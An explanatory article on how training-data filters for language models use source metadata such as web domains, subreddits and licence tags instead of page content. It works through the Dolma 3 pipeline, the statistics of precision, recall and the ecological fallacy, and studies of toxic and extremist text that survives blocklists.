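# When source metadata stands in for content in training data filters

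## What does a training data filter look at?

A training data filter is a rule for deciding which text, code or images an AI model learns from. Developers of large language models take most of their training data from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and they discard most of what they take. They try to remove spam, pornography, private records, duplicate pages, the exam questions they will later use to test the model, and sometimes information that could help someone build a weapon. The archive holds hundreds of billions of pages, too many for people to read, so software does the sorting.

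A training data filter can use an item's source metadata or its content. Source metadata are the recorded facts about where an item came from, such as its website, the account that posted it, its licence tag or its date. A source filter keeps or drops the item based on these facts alone, while a content filter reads the item itself. Developers usually care about a content property, which is something true of the item whoever published it, such as being hateful or containing a test question. A source filter then relies on a proxy, an easily read feature that stands in for that property. For example, most pages on a pornographic website are pornographic, so the website's name is often a good enough proxy. The filter will still misclassify some pages, and developers rarely find out which, because they use the filter to avoid reading them.

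### One page on its way through

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data and recipe for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the steps used to build one of these datasets, Dolma 3. These steps are a fair guide to other pipelines, since *FLUX* (2026), which presents its own pipeline, calls the core design of existing ones "largely homogeneous".

Suppose the page is an article about beekeeping on a hobbyist's small site. Common Crawl visits the page, stores a copy with the address and the date, and releases the copy in one of its periodic dumps. The Olmo team took 104 dumps, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. The end date is already a source filter, since it excludes every later page regardless of content. An extraction tool then removes the menus and HTML code, leaving the article's text.

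The next step is the URL blocklist, a list of web domains (such as example.org) or page addresses that the developer uses to drop pages without reading their text. The Olmo team used it to target spam and adult content, removing pages whose addresses contained words, or parts of words, from lists that two earlier datasets had used. Developers differ on whether they extract text before or after applying the blocklist. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model from Abu Dhabi, also puts extraction first, while *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-language model for phones, describes blocklists as a step that commonly comes before extraction. Applying the blocklist first avoids extracting text from pages that will be dropped anyway.

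The later filters read the text, though crudely. Dolma 3's heuristic rules use counts to remove pages that are too short or too long, or that have too many symbols or too much internal repetition. Other rules delete single lines such as "items in cart". The length rule alone removed 40% of the pool, and the symbol rule removed another 22%. Counts are also proxies, and sometimes poor ones. The American company Reflection tested a standard set of such rules on the web pages about mathematics, code and science that it had chosen for its Beam model. The rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each group, according to the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026).

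Next, a small classifier (a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort items into groups) estimates whether the bee article is in English. After a final set of rules about odd sentences, 38.7 billion documents remained, about 15% of the pool.

Deduplication cut these to 9.7 billion. The Olmo team first removed identical texts, then near-identical ones, then long passages that recur across pages. All three steps find duplicates by content, but the choice of which copy to keep can depend on source metadata. If another site has copied the bee article and changed only the footer, the text gives little reason to prefer one version, and the Olmo team kept whichever Common Crawl had visited last. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on the successor to K2-V2, instead ranks its named datasets, with a mathematics collection and Wikipedia at the top and general web crawls at the bottom, and keeps the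 copy from the higher-ranked one. For identical code files, Reflection prefers the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, which are signs of popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Two more small classifiers then give the surviving article a topic and a quality score. Each of the 24 topics is divided into 20 quality tiers, making 480 bins, and the team favoured science, software and the higher tiers when drawing its training text. The final mix contained about 3.15 billion web documents, one in eighty of those at the start.

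The last step is benchmark decontamination, which removes text that also appears in the tests (benchmarks) developers use to compare models. The usual method is n-gram overlap, a search for shared runs of n words or tokens. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open dataset, converts the benchmark text to lower case, removes common words, and splits the rest into runs of 13. It discards runs that come from exam instructions or that also occur in the benchmark's own training portion, then searches the training data for the remaining runs. Reflection also uses runs of 13, and deletes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct runs in any one test item. Because the percentage is based on the test item's runs, a short question counts in full even in a long page.

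The Olmo team decontaminated only the data for the later, shorter stages of training, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end. The bee article would therefore go through this check only if it were used in those stages, and a test question on the hobbyist's site could remain in the data for the main stage.

### The kinds of source metadata

In this sequence the web domain does most of the source filtering. Developers also use other recorded facts.

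| Kind of metadata | Example of its use |
|---|---|
| Web domain | *From Data to Device*: the team drops pages on sites that a public list files under adult content, advertising, malware, phishing or fake news |
| Account or community | WebText: OpenAI took pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up |
| Licence tag | *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT*: Reflection removes code files with restrictive licences |
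| Crawler opt-out | *Olmo 3*: the crawler that collects academic PDFs obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone |
| Date | *Olmo 3*: the web pool ends on 31 December 2024 |
| Dataset name | *K2-Horizon*: the rank of the dataset decides which duplicate survives |
| Species label | A developer of a model for DNA leaves out every genome that a database lists under a human virus |

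WebText is the classic case of using a community as a proxy for quality. OpenAI built it in 2019 to train GPT-2, after finding that too much of Common Crawl was junk. It collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes), instead of grading the pages themselves. About 8 million documents remained after cleaning. Reddit users had voted for many different reasons, often because something was funny, and had not been asked to judge whether a page would make good training data.

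Common Crawl records the date it visited each page, but the date the page was written is harder to get. *CORTEX* (2026), a method for organising web data by subject, needed an additional tool because its main extraction tool did not reliably recover publication dates. Its comparison with four well-known pipelines lists none of them as extracting such metadata.

### Why developers start with the source

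The obvious reason to filter by source metadata is that it takes less computing time than analyzing content. In Dolma 3, the blocklist took 1.7% of the processing time to check all 252.6 billion documents, while quality classifiers took 24.6%. If the classifiers ran last, as the order of the team's descriptions suggests, they scored only the remaining 15% of documents and took nearly a hundred times as long per document as the blocklist.

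A source filter can also run before any text is downloaded. For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, the developers looked up Turkish pages in Common Crawl's index and downloaded only the parts of the archive that held them. They checked the language again in the downloaded text, so the metadata only had to be accurate enough to narrow the search. Filtering before download is even more useful for illegal or dangerous material, because the developer never stores the files it excludes.

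A blocklist also gives people a kind of control that a classifier's score does not. It is a plain file, so an outsider can check whether a site is on it, the site's owner can dispute the entry, and the developer can delete the entry and know exactly what will change. A single entry also removes an entire site, including pages in languages that the developer's classifiers handle badly and pages that the site has yet to publish. This is convenient when the whole site is bad but a problem when its content is mixed. Researchers have measured blocklists both removing harmless pages and missing harmful ones.

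Developers therefore seldom filter by source alone. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026), on a model for text and images that the Singapore government agency HTX built with the French company Mistral AI, describes two tiers of safety filtering. At the "metadata level", a maintained list of blocked web domains and a set of pattern rules for addresses exclude suspect sources before their material enters the collection. At the "content level", text and image classifiers scan the material that gets through. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) similarly pairs a filter for known malicious web domains with a classifier for sensitive content. Neither report gives the share of unwanted material that each level caught, so readers can't tell how much the domain lists contributed.

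### What it means to read the content

Some content checks need almost no computation, while others need a great deal. Keyword rules need very little. The Olmo team, for example, dropped PDFs in which spam terms made up more than 0.4% of the words. Hash matching needs only slightly more. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and a developer can recognise a known file by comparing fingerprints, without keeping a copy of it. Reflection used hashes of the extracted text to reduce 245 billion raw pages to 97 billion. An ordinary hash changes completely if even one comma in the file changes, so it matches only exact copies. Perceptual hashes, which are common for images, also match slightly altered copies.

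Small classifiers cost more than these, large language models cost more still, and people cost the most. Developers tend to use the more expensive methods to train or guide cheaper ones. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) had a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) label 14 million web documents for qualities such as how quickly the information goes out of date. They used the labels to train a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and then a classifier with 73 million that ran 50 times as fast. The Allen Institute had human annotators identify types of PDF that nobody means to publish, such as bank statements. Two mid-sized language models then applied the resulting scheme to 156 million files.

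Even these checks often read only part of the item. One of the institute's two models was given the first page of each PDF, and the other the first 5,000 characters. The fast classifier of Varshney and colleagues works from a numerical summary of at most 512 tokens. It came close to the slower model on qualities that are apparent from the opening paragraphs, but fell 17.4% behind in naming the type of document, which depends on the whole text. A content filter may miss problems that start in a page's tenth paragraph because, like a blocklist, it doesn't read that far.

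### Counting the mistakes

If 100 of 10,000 pages are hateful, the base rate, the share of all items that have the property, is 1%. Suppose a blocklist removes 200 pages, 40 of them hateful. Its precision, the share of removed items that have the property, is 20%. Its recall, the share of items with the property that it removed, is 40%. Removing pages at random would give a precision of 1%, so the blocklist is twenty times more precise than chance. It still removes four harmless pages for every hateful one and leaves 60 hateful pages in.

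Low base rates reduce the precision of even good filters. Reflection built a detector for scanned pages on which its text-recognition software had got stuck and repeated text. The detector had a recall of 92.0% and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean pages, yet its precision was 89.5%. These figures imply that about one page in 180 was faulty. Among 10,000 pages, the detector would catch about 51 of 55 faulty ones and wrongly flag 6 clean ones, so about one flag in ten would be wrong.

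Recall is harder to measure than precision because the misses are scattered among the items the filter let through. A random sample would have held too few faulty pages, so Reflection oversampled the kinds of page most at risk and then weighted the results to match the full collection. Measuring a blocklist's recall this way means reading pages from sites nobody had suspected.

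## How much can a source reveal about one document?

A blocklist works well when the unwanted pages are concentrated on a few sites, and badly when they are scattered over many. A developer who knows how large each source is and what fraction of its pages are unwanted can use simple arithmetic to calculate the best result any source filter could achieve.

### The arithmetic of blocking

Suppose that source s supplies a share w_s of the documents in a corpus (the whole collection of training text), and that a fraction p_s of its documents have some property, such as being harmful. Adding up w_s × p_s over all sources gives the base rate, b. If the developer blocks certain sources, the outcome depends on two sums over those sources alone:

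recall = (sum of w_s × p_s) ÷ b

harmless text lost, as a share of the corpus = sum of w_s × (1 − p_s)

The developer can only block or keep a source as a whole. Blocking source s removes p_s ÷ (1 − p_s) harmful documents for each harmless one. That ratio grows with p_s, so the best policy is to block sources in order from the highest p_s to the lowest and stop when too many harmless documents are being lost. No other rule based on the source alone gives a higher recall for the same loss of harmless documents.

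How good this trade-off is depends on how much p_s varies between sources. Blocking sites would be no better than deleting pages at random if every source had the same p_s, and it would make no mistakes if every p_s were either 0 or 1.

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 500 are harmful. The documents come from websites in three tiers, and the developer knows each document's tier but nothing else about it.

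| Tier | Documents | Harmful | p_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| B | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |
| C | 899,000 | 100 | 0.01% |

The developer could block tier A, block tiers A and B, or run a content classifier over everything. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Filter | Harmful removed | Recall | Harmless lost | Precision |
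|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 200 | 40% | 800 | 20% |
| Block A and B | 400 | 80% | 100,600 | 0.4% |
| Content classifier | 450 | 90% | 9,995 | 4.3% |

Blocking tier A removes only four harmless documents for each harmful one, while blocking tier B removes 499. To match the classifier's recall, the source filter would also have to drop a random half of tier C, which would bring the total loss to about 550,000 harmless documents.

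The classifier also deletes many harmless documents, 22 for each harmful one, because the base rate is so low. A developer who could accept losing only 1,000 harmless documents would do better to block tier A than to use the classifier at this setting. A developer could also combine the two by running the classifier only on tiers A and B, which make up about a tenth of the corpus. If the classifier is equally accurate in every tier, this removes 360 harmful documents and 1,006 harmless ones.

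### Splitting the variance

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much a group reveals about its members. Let Y be 1 for a harmful document and 0 for a harmless one. The variance of Y, which measures how much documents differ, is b(1 − b), and it splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(p_s) + E[p_s(1 − p_s)]

Here E is the average over sources, weighted by w_s so that larger sources count for more. The first part, Var(p_s), is the variation between sources, which is large when some sources are much worse than others. The second part is the variation within sources, or the uncertainty that remains once the developer knows where a document came from. A source whose pages are all harmful or all harmless adds nothing to this second part, and a source with an even mixture adds the most for its size.

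Dividing the first part by the total gives the share of the variance that the source explains. In the invented corpus, Var(Y) is about 0.00050 and Var(p_s) about 0.00004, so the tier explains about 8%.

The 8% measures how well the tier predicts Y across the whole corpus. The prediction is poor because most documents in tier A are harmless and most harmful documents are in other tiers. A blocklist can still remove 40% of the harm while discarding little of the corpus, because that share of the harm is concentrated in a small part of it.

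The area under the ROC curve gives a much more favourable result. Health researchers in Slovenia and elsewhere often make a similar inference about places, using a neighbourhood's deprivation as a proxy for that of its residents. Lokar, Zagar and Zadnik (2019), in *Estimation of the Ecological Fallacy in the Geographical Analysis*, tested this proxy with an ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, with ties counting half, and guessing gives 0.5. For the tiers of the invented corpus, the area is 0.87. A developer couldn't work out what would be lost by blocking tier B from either the 8% or the 0.87, so it is safer to look at recall and losses for each possible cut-off.

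### How much websites vary inside

The clearest published measurements of how much a source reveals about a document concern quality and political slant, not harm. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) examined ten classifiers that score web pages for training, six for quality and four for topic, using 3.01 million Common Crawl pages from 532,628 hosts (a host is a full site name, such as en.wikipedia.org). Depending on the classifier, differences between hosts accounted for 43 to 62% of the variance in scores.

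Some of that half may come from language. Pages on one site usually share a language, and DCLM, one of the quality classifiers, gave the median non-English host a score of 0.29 and the median English host 0.0005. A classifier can therefore score a site's pages consistently high or low for reasons unrelated to their quality.

The source explains less about political slant. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied about a hundred large American news outlets. Two experts rated a sample of articles from −3 (very left-wing) to 3 (very right-wing). Differences between outlets accounted for only 30% of the variance. The team also used a language model to rate about a million articles. The average Fox News article was 0.88 points to the right of the average *New York Times* article, yet at least half of each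 outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the other way.

The 30% figure includes a correction for rating errors. Random errors are unrelated to the outlet, so they add variation within every outlet and make the source look less informative in a raw calculation. Braghieri's team used the disagreement between the two experts to estimate the errors and subtract them. Ostendorff's figures describe raw classifier scores, so they could understate the source's share for the same reason, even though language pushes it up.

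Much of the variation in slant within an outlet is between opinion pieces and other articles, which its editors already separate. In the data of Braghieri and colleagues, 43% of opinion pieces had a slant of at least 2 in either direction, compared with 2% of other articles. A filter that could distinguish opinion pages from news pages would therefore predict how slanted an article is better than one that used only the web domain. In general, dividing sources into smaller ones never reduces the share of the variance that they explain, and usually increases it.

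Accounts are one such smaller unit. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *Form Without Function* (2026) counted 688,418 toxic, manipulative or malicious items, 27.6% of everything posted. It calls this content highly concentrated because ten accounts produced 20.5% of it. Blocking those ten accounts would still leave about four-fifths of it in place. Similarly, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that most Twitter users had a low average toxicity score, but a significant fraction had posted at least one highly toxic tweet.

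In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much a filter can lose by choosing text by group instead of page by page. They sorted web pages into 576 groups by topic and format, such as science tutorials or sports news. They let a quality filter select training text, then drew at random as much text from each group as the filter had taken, and trained a one-billion-parameter model on each selection. The random draw kept 84% of the improvement in average test scores for the FineWeb-Edu filter but only 35% for DCLM, so most of DCLM's benefit came from picking particular pages within a group. The groups were not websites, but a blocklist has the same limitation because it can't pick pages within a site.

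### Estimating p_s

Ranking sources by p_s assumes that the developer knows p_s, and learning it requires a person or a program to read pages. The other number, w_s, is easy to find because *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides statistics for each web domain across 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

When a property is common, a few pages from a host give a useful estimate of how often it occurs in the rest. Ostendorff compared the share of high-quality pages in a small sample from each host with the share in the host's remaining pages. With three sampled pages, the rank correlation was 0.53, where 1 would mean that both shares put the hosts in the same order. With five pages it was 0.57, and it levelled off at around 15 to 20 pages. All the hosts had at least ten pages in the data, or at least thirty in a second test on a full crawl.

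Detecting rare properties requires far larger samples. If two in every thousand pages on a site are harmful, which is the average rate for tier B, a random sample of 100 pages would contain no harmful pages 82% of the time. The developer would then probably conclude that the site was clean.

Most sites have too few pages for a good estimate. In a cleaned Common Crawl collection of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 web domains with more than 1,000 documents and 14.7 million with fewer. A small site can reach the top of the ranking by chance. If the developer has seen only one of its pages and that page is harmful, the estimate of p_s is 100%. Grouping small sites into tiers gives steadier estimates but treats different sites as if they were the same.

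The pages in a corpus are also not always a fair sample of the site. Braghieri and colleagues found that extreme articles were four times as likely as moderate ones to circulate widely on Facebook. A dataset of links that people shared, like WebText, might therefore over-represent an outlet's more extreme articles, and a p_s measured on the outlet's full output would then be too low.

### The ecological fallacy

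Even a perfectly measured p_s describes a group. Inferring a fact about an individual from the group it belongs to is what social scientists call the ecological fallacy. "Ecological" here refers to data about areas, such as states or districts.

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 US census to show how wrong inferences from groups to individuals can be. Across the nine census divisions, the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents correlated at 0.946, close to the maximum of 1. Among individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was only 0.203. Most Black people could read, even in the regions with the most illiteracy.

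For immigrants, even the sign of the correlation changed. Across divisions, the correlation between foreign-born share and illiteracy was −0.619, so divisions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy. Among individuals it was positive, at 0.118, because about 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate, so their divisions had less illiteracy despite their own higher rate.

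This can happen because a region's percentages are only totals. They fix how many residents were foreign-born and how many were illiterate, but many different numbers of people who were both would fit the same totals. Robinson gave the exact relation between the correlations, which one can rearrange as:

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

Here r is the correlation among individuals, r_e the correlation among groups, and r_w the average correlation within groups. The symbol η_X measures how strongly the property X clusters by group, and its square is the share of variance from the previous calculation, Var(p_s) ÷ Var(Y).

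A developer might notice that websites with many spelling mistakes also have many harmful pages, and decide to delete misspelt pages. If the website explains 8% of the variance in each property, the correlation among pages is 0.08 times the correlation among websites plus 0.92 times the correlation inside websites, so even a perfect correlation among websites would add only 0.08. On a given website, the mistakes could be in the readers' comments while the harmful material is in carefully edited articles.

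The idea is older than Robinson's paper. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes an article that traces it to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939 and credits Selvin with naming it in 1958. The spelling rule is an example of the fallacy in the strict sense quoted in *What can ecological studies tell us about death?*, which is assuming that an association between two variables is the same for groups and for individuals.

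A developer can blocklist a source without claiming that every page in it is harmful. If 20% of the 1,000 pages in tier A are harmful, a page drawn at random has a 20% chance of being harmful, and the developer may reasonably decide that this is too risky. But it is a mistake to treat that risk as a finding about each page. If the developer records all 1,000 pages as harmful, 800 of the records are false, and a classifier trained on them would learn from those errors.

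### Five ways the proxy breaks

A source filter can go wrong in five distinct ways, and better measurement of p_s helps with only some of them.

- Mixed sources: the site has both harmful and harmless pages, so any decision about the whole site is wrong for some of them.
- Copies elsewhere: the developer blocks one site, but the same text is also on another.
- Change over time: the site has become better or worse since somebody assessed it.
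- Wrong labels: the record of where a document came from is false, or the list of bad sources has errors or gaps.
- Deliberate exploitation: someone who knows the rule places harmful material on a source that the filter trusts.

Even a single discussion can mix toxic and non-toxic text. *Form Without Function* found that only 29.8% of toxic replies on Moltbook were under posts that were also toxic.

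News outlets with different slants often publish identical agency stories, and these copies reduce a blocklist's recall. If a blocklist covers 80% of the sites that might carry a text, and five of those sites carry it independently, at least one copy gets through 67% of the time. Later deduplication doesn't help, since it keeps one of the surviving copies.

There is some evidence that old pages make a site's rating less accurate. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) used 25,141 articles from 300 websites to try to reproduce expert ratings of how factual each site was. A method that counted the articles classified as true, mixed or misleading matched the experts' rating for 90% of the sites, and one that gave recent articles more weight matched 95%. However, the second method also converted the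 counts into proportions, which may account for part of the gain because the sites had very different numbers of articles.

Published lists of bad sources overlap surprisingly little. *CRED-1* (2026), a dataset of unreliable websites, combines two such lists, OpenSources and Iffy.news. Only 193 of its 2,672 domains were on both. *CRED-1* treats the overlap as independent confirmation, which is fair for those 193. The lists may have been compiled for different purposes, so a site's absence from one doesn't always indicate disagreement. Still, a developer who filtered with only one list would have let through hundreds of sites on the other.

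## Do lists of bad websites keep toxic text out?

Many developers use the same URL blocklist, UT1, which comes from a university in Toulouse. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), it is usually used to control what people can open on school computers, and it groups sites by theme, such as adult sites and gambling. People and software both add entries, and its maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week. *FLUX* still applies it near the start of its pipeline.

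The list consists almost entirely of pornography sites. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, counted the entries in the categories they used to filter training data for the Falcon models. About 4.5 million of the 4.6 million were adult sites. The category for hate and racism had 390, fewer than one in 10,000. A developer can therefore apply the whole list and still do very little about hateful text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) likewise says that such blocklists in general may work well against pornography but don't directly address other toxic text.

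A longer list doesn't seem to solve this. For *WanJuan-CC* (2024), an English web dataset, the developers compiled a list of about 13 million unsafe domains but still added a list of 36,289 unsafe words and two classifiers, one for toxicity and one for pornography.

### What is left after filtering

C4 and FineWeb are widely used datasets made by cleaning Common Crawl. C4 drops every page that contains a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. FineWeb instead filters "on the URL level", according to the datasheet in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which warns that a significant number of toxic or harmful documents remain.

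In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages from each dataset and a million from raw Common Crawl. They counted a page as toxic if it promoted harm, but not if it only discussed it, as a news report about a riot would.

| Toxic pages, by type of harm | Common Crawl | C4 (word list) | FineWeb (site list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
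| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted, such as extreme dieting | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Sexual material is much rarer in both cleaned datasets than in the raw crawl, while hate and violence are no rarer. Both pipelines also discard many other pages, such as those of online shops, so hate's share can rise without any being added. The small rise in that share still suggests that neither pipeline removed hateful pages at a higher rate than ordinary ones.

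The differences of a tenth of a point are too small to trust. On a test set of 491 pages that two specialists had labelled, GPT-4o found only 61% of the pages promoting hate or violence, and 27% of the pages it flagged for this were false alarms. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the site list, because FineWeb differs from the raw crawl in many other ways. (Mendu and colleagues themselves attribute the lower toxicity of both datasets to keyword filtering, which doesn't match FineWeb's datasheet.)

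### Extremist text in Dolma

A more direct way to judge site lists is to find harmful documents first and then check where they came from. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) did this for Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3.

Dolma's web pages had already gone through a content filter. According to *Dolma* (2024), two small classifiers scored every sentence, one for hate and one for sexual content, and the developers deleted sentences that scored above a threshold. Their lenient threshold removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text. Small test models generally did better when trained on text filtered with a much stricter threshold, but that threshold would have removed 29 to 35% and left too little text. The web pipeline that *Dolma* describes has no site blocklist. The harmful documents that Nikolaev and Mattheis found had therefore passed a content filter, and the question is whether a site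 list would have stopped them.

The researchers drew 200,000 documents at random and screened them using three definitions of extremism. The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance that aims to destroy other people's rights, overturn liberal democracy, or make either easier. J. M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can't succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Alex Schmid's definition is a list of traits, such as being antidemocratic, intolerant and willing to use violence.

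Four language models applied each definition separately and then all three together. A model that applies the definitions correctly should flag more documents when meeting any one of them is enough. Llama 3.3 failed this check, flagging 1,356 documents under Berger's definition alone but 1,262 under the combined definitions. Gemma 4, the most conservative model, flagged 390 under the combined definitions. GPT-4o mini then checked those 390 and agreed on 217.

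Mattheis, who specialises in extremist speech, read 30 of the documents that both models had flagged, ten for each definition. She classed ten as extremist. Nine of these were right-wing, including two that called for violence, and one was left-wing. Six more were hate speech without an extremist narrative. The remaining 14 included four news articles about extremism or terrorism, four texts that were violent or highly partisan but not extremist, and four about local politics that she couldn't judge without more context. One of the last two tried to make extreme ideas seem normal, and the other was harmless.

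Since about half of the 30 texts were extremist or hateful, Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that the sample contained roughly 100 such documents, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents apart from code, so the same rate would mean 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. They claim only "hundreds of thousands", which would still be true if they had overcounted tenfold.

The estimate rests on one person's reading of 30 texts. If those texts were a random sample, the true share of harmful documents among those flagged could plausibly be between 36% and 70%. A larger unknown is how many harmful documents the models missed, because nobody reread the ones they rejected. Nikolaev and Mattheis therefore treat their figure as a lower bound. Mendu and colleagues found a rate of 0.3% for hate and violence in C4 and FineWeb, which is six times as high, but their category is broader.

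### Where the extremist documents came from

Dolma records each document's web domain, so Nikolaev and Mattheis could look up the sources of the extremist and hateful texts. Each text came from a different domain. Their published list has 15 of these sites, most of which supplied just one document to the whole sample of 200,000, and none supplied more than four.

They concluded that domain statistics have limited value for screening out harmful documents. This is true of the statistics, but the counts are low partly because the sample is small. Each sampled document stands for about 25,000 in Dolma, so a site with 10,000 pages there would have about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in the sample. Some of the sites with one document may therefore be large and extremist throughout. The counts show that a developer can't discover such sites by tallying a random sample, but an expert who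 already knew of them could put them on a list.

The descriptions of the sites are better evidence against relying on a list. Two are white nationalist websites, which an expert would readily block. Others include an Israeli news site, a think tank, a Catholic media platform and a service that hosts email newsletters. Few people would block a whole news site because of one hateful document, especially since some of the harmful texts were reader comments.

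One source was an archive of leaked chats from extremist groups. Investigators run it to expose extremism, but the training text taken from its pages would include the extremists' own words. Another was Uncyclopedia, a satirical encyclopedia. Four of the 15 sites, including one of the white nationalist ones, were blogs on Blogspot or WordPress. A blocklist would need a separate entry for each blog, since blocking a whole platform would also remove its harmless blogs.

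Nikolaev and Mattheis also looked up Kiwi Farms, a forum known for coordinated harassment campaigns, which they already knew to be in Dolma. It had supplied five documents, more than any of the 15 sites. They concluded that some domain filtering was "perhaps in order".

### Harmless text lost

Site lists and word lists both remove harmless text, but in different ways. Most of the measured losses come from word lists, although critics often discuss the two together as "blocklists".

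Before using the UT1 blocklist, Penedo and colleagues tested it on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%. Some entries matched a single page and others as many as 79,000, so the team inspected every entry with more than 4,000 matches, of which there can't have been more than about 1,500. They found fewer than 100 wrongly listed sites, including blogging platforms and news sites about pop culture, but these sites were so large that their pages made up a significant part of what the list removed.

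These mistakes are easy to correct because a few entries cause most of the damage. The team deleted the mistaken entries and kept the rest of the list. They would not have inspected a harmless site with 3,000 matches, so some losses probably remained.

Word lists remove text from sites across the whole web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined 100,000 documents that C4's word list had removed. The researchers grouped them by vocabulary and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list had removed 42% of the documents that a statistical model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. A developer can't fix this by restoring a few large sites, because the losses depend on how people write and what they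 write about.

Penedo and colleagues used only web addresses to filter adult content because they were concerned that classifiers remove too much text from minorities and that word lists remove legal and medical pages. However, they also banned some addresses for the words in them, which brings back a little of the word-list problem. They left out short strings that occur inside innocent words such as "Massachusetts", and required two matches for milder words such as "webcam".

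Site lists may do less harm to minorities, but the most systematic comparison of harm filters doesn't test this. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports and identified eight kinds of filtering strategy, including URL blocklists. They then tested two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers, but no site lists.

They tested which people the filters remove from the data. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages from Common Crawl, found the named people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin. They then counted how many mentions of these people each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones.

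| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Word list based on Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Under both word lists and all three toxicity classifiers, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. The losses were small, at no more than 4.2%. Part of the gap seems to come from pornography, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was "pornographic actor". A site list that targets adult websites might well remove many of the same mentions, so there is little reason to assume it would affect men and women equally.

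The quality classifiers removed far more text, but they weren't aimed at toxicity and didn't reduce it much. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained one of them to prefer text resembling OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText, the collection of pages that Reddit users had voted up. It removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so a toxic sentence was more likely than an average one to survive.

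Developers can also combine lists of websites with lists of banned expressions in a way that keeps the errors of both. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocked the sites on the UT1 list and any other site where the share of pages with banned expressions exceeded a low threshold. A few such pages could therefore exclude a whole site. The researchers explained that they had put recall ahead of precision and that the blocklist included many harmless websites.

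### Banned communities

On a platform such as Reddit, a developer can block individual communities (subreddits) instead of the whole website. Reddit has already identified some candidates by banning certain subreddits and quarantining others, which restricts access to them.

Dolma's Reddit section leaves out 26,123 subreddits. The developers merged several lists of banned communities and added every subreddit where more than 10% of posts were tagged as adult content. In a community just over that limit, almost 90% of posts are untagged. Dolma separately drops posts that their authors tagged as adult, so the 10% rule mainly removes untagged posts and comments from these communities. Some of those will be explicit, but *Dolma* does not report how many.

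The label is less informative when a dataset contains pages that a community's members linked to but didn't necessarily write. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) traced the roughly 8 million documents in OpenWebText back to the subreddits where people had shared them. At least 212,000, or about 3%, came from links on banned or quarantined subreddits. These documents were substantially more toxic than those from other subreddits.

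The documents from banned or quarantined subreddits can't all have been toxic. The researchers counted a document as toxic if Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave it a score of at least 0.5, and 2.1% of OpenWebText, or about 170,000 documents, met this standard. Even if all of these had come from those subreddits, a fifth of the subreddits' documents would still have been non-toxic, and the real proportion is surely much higher.

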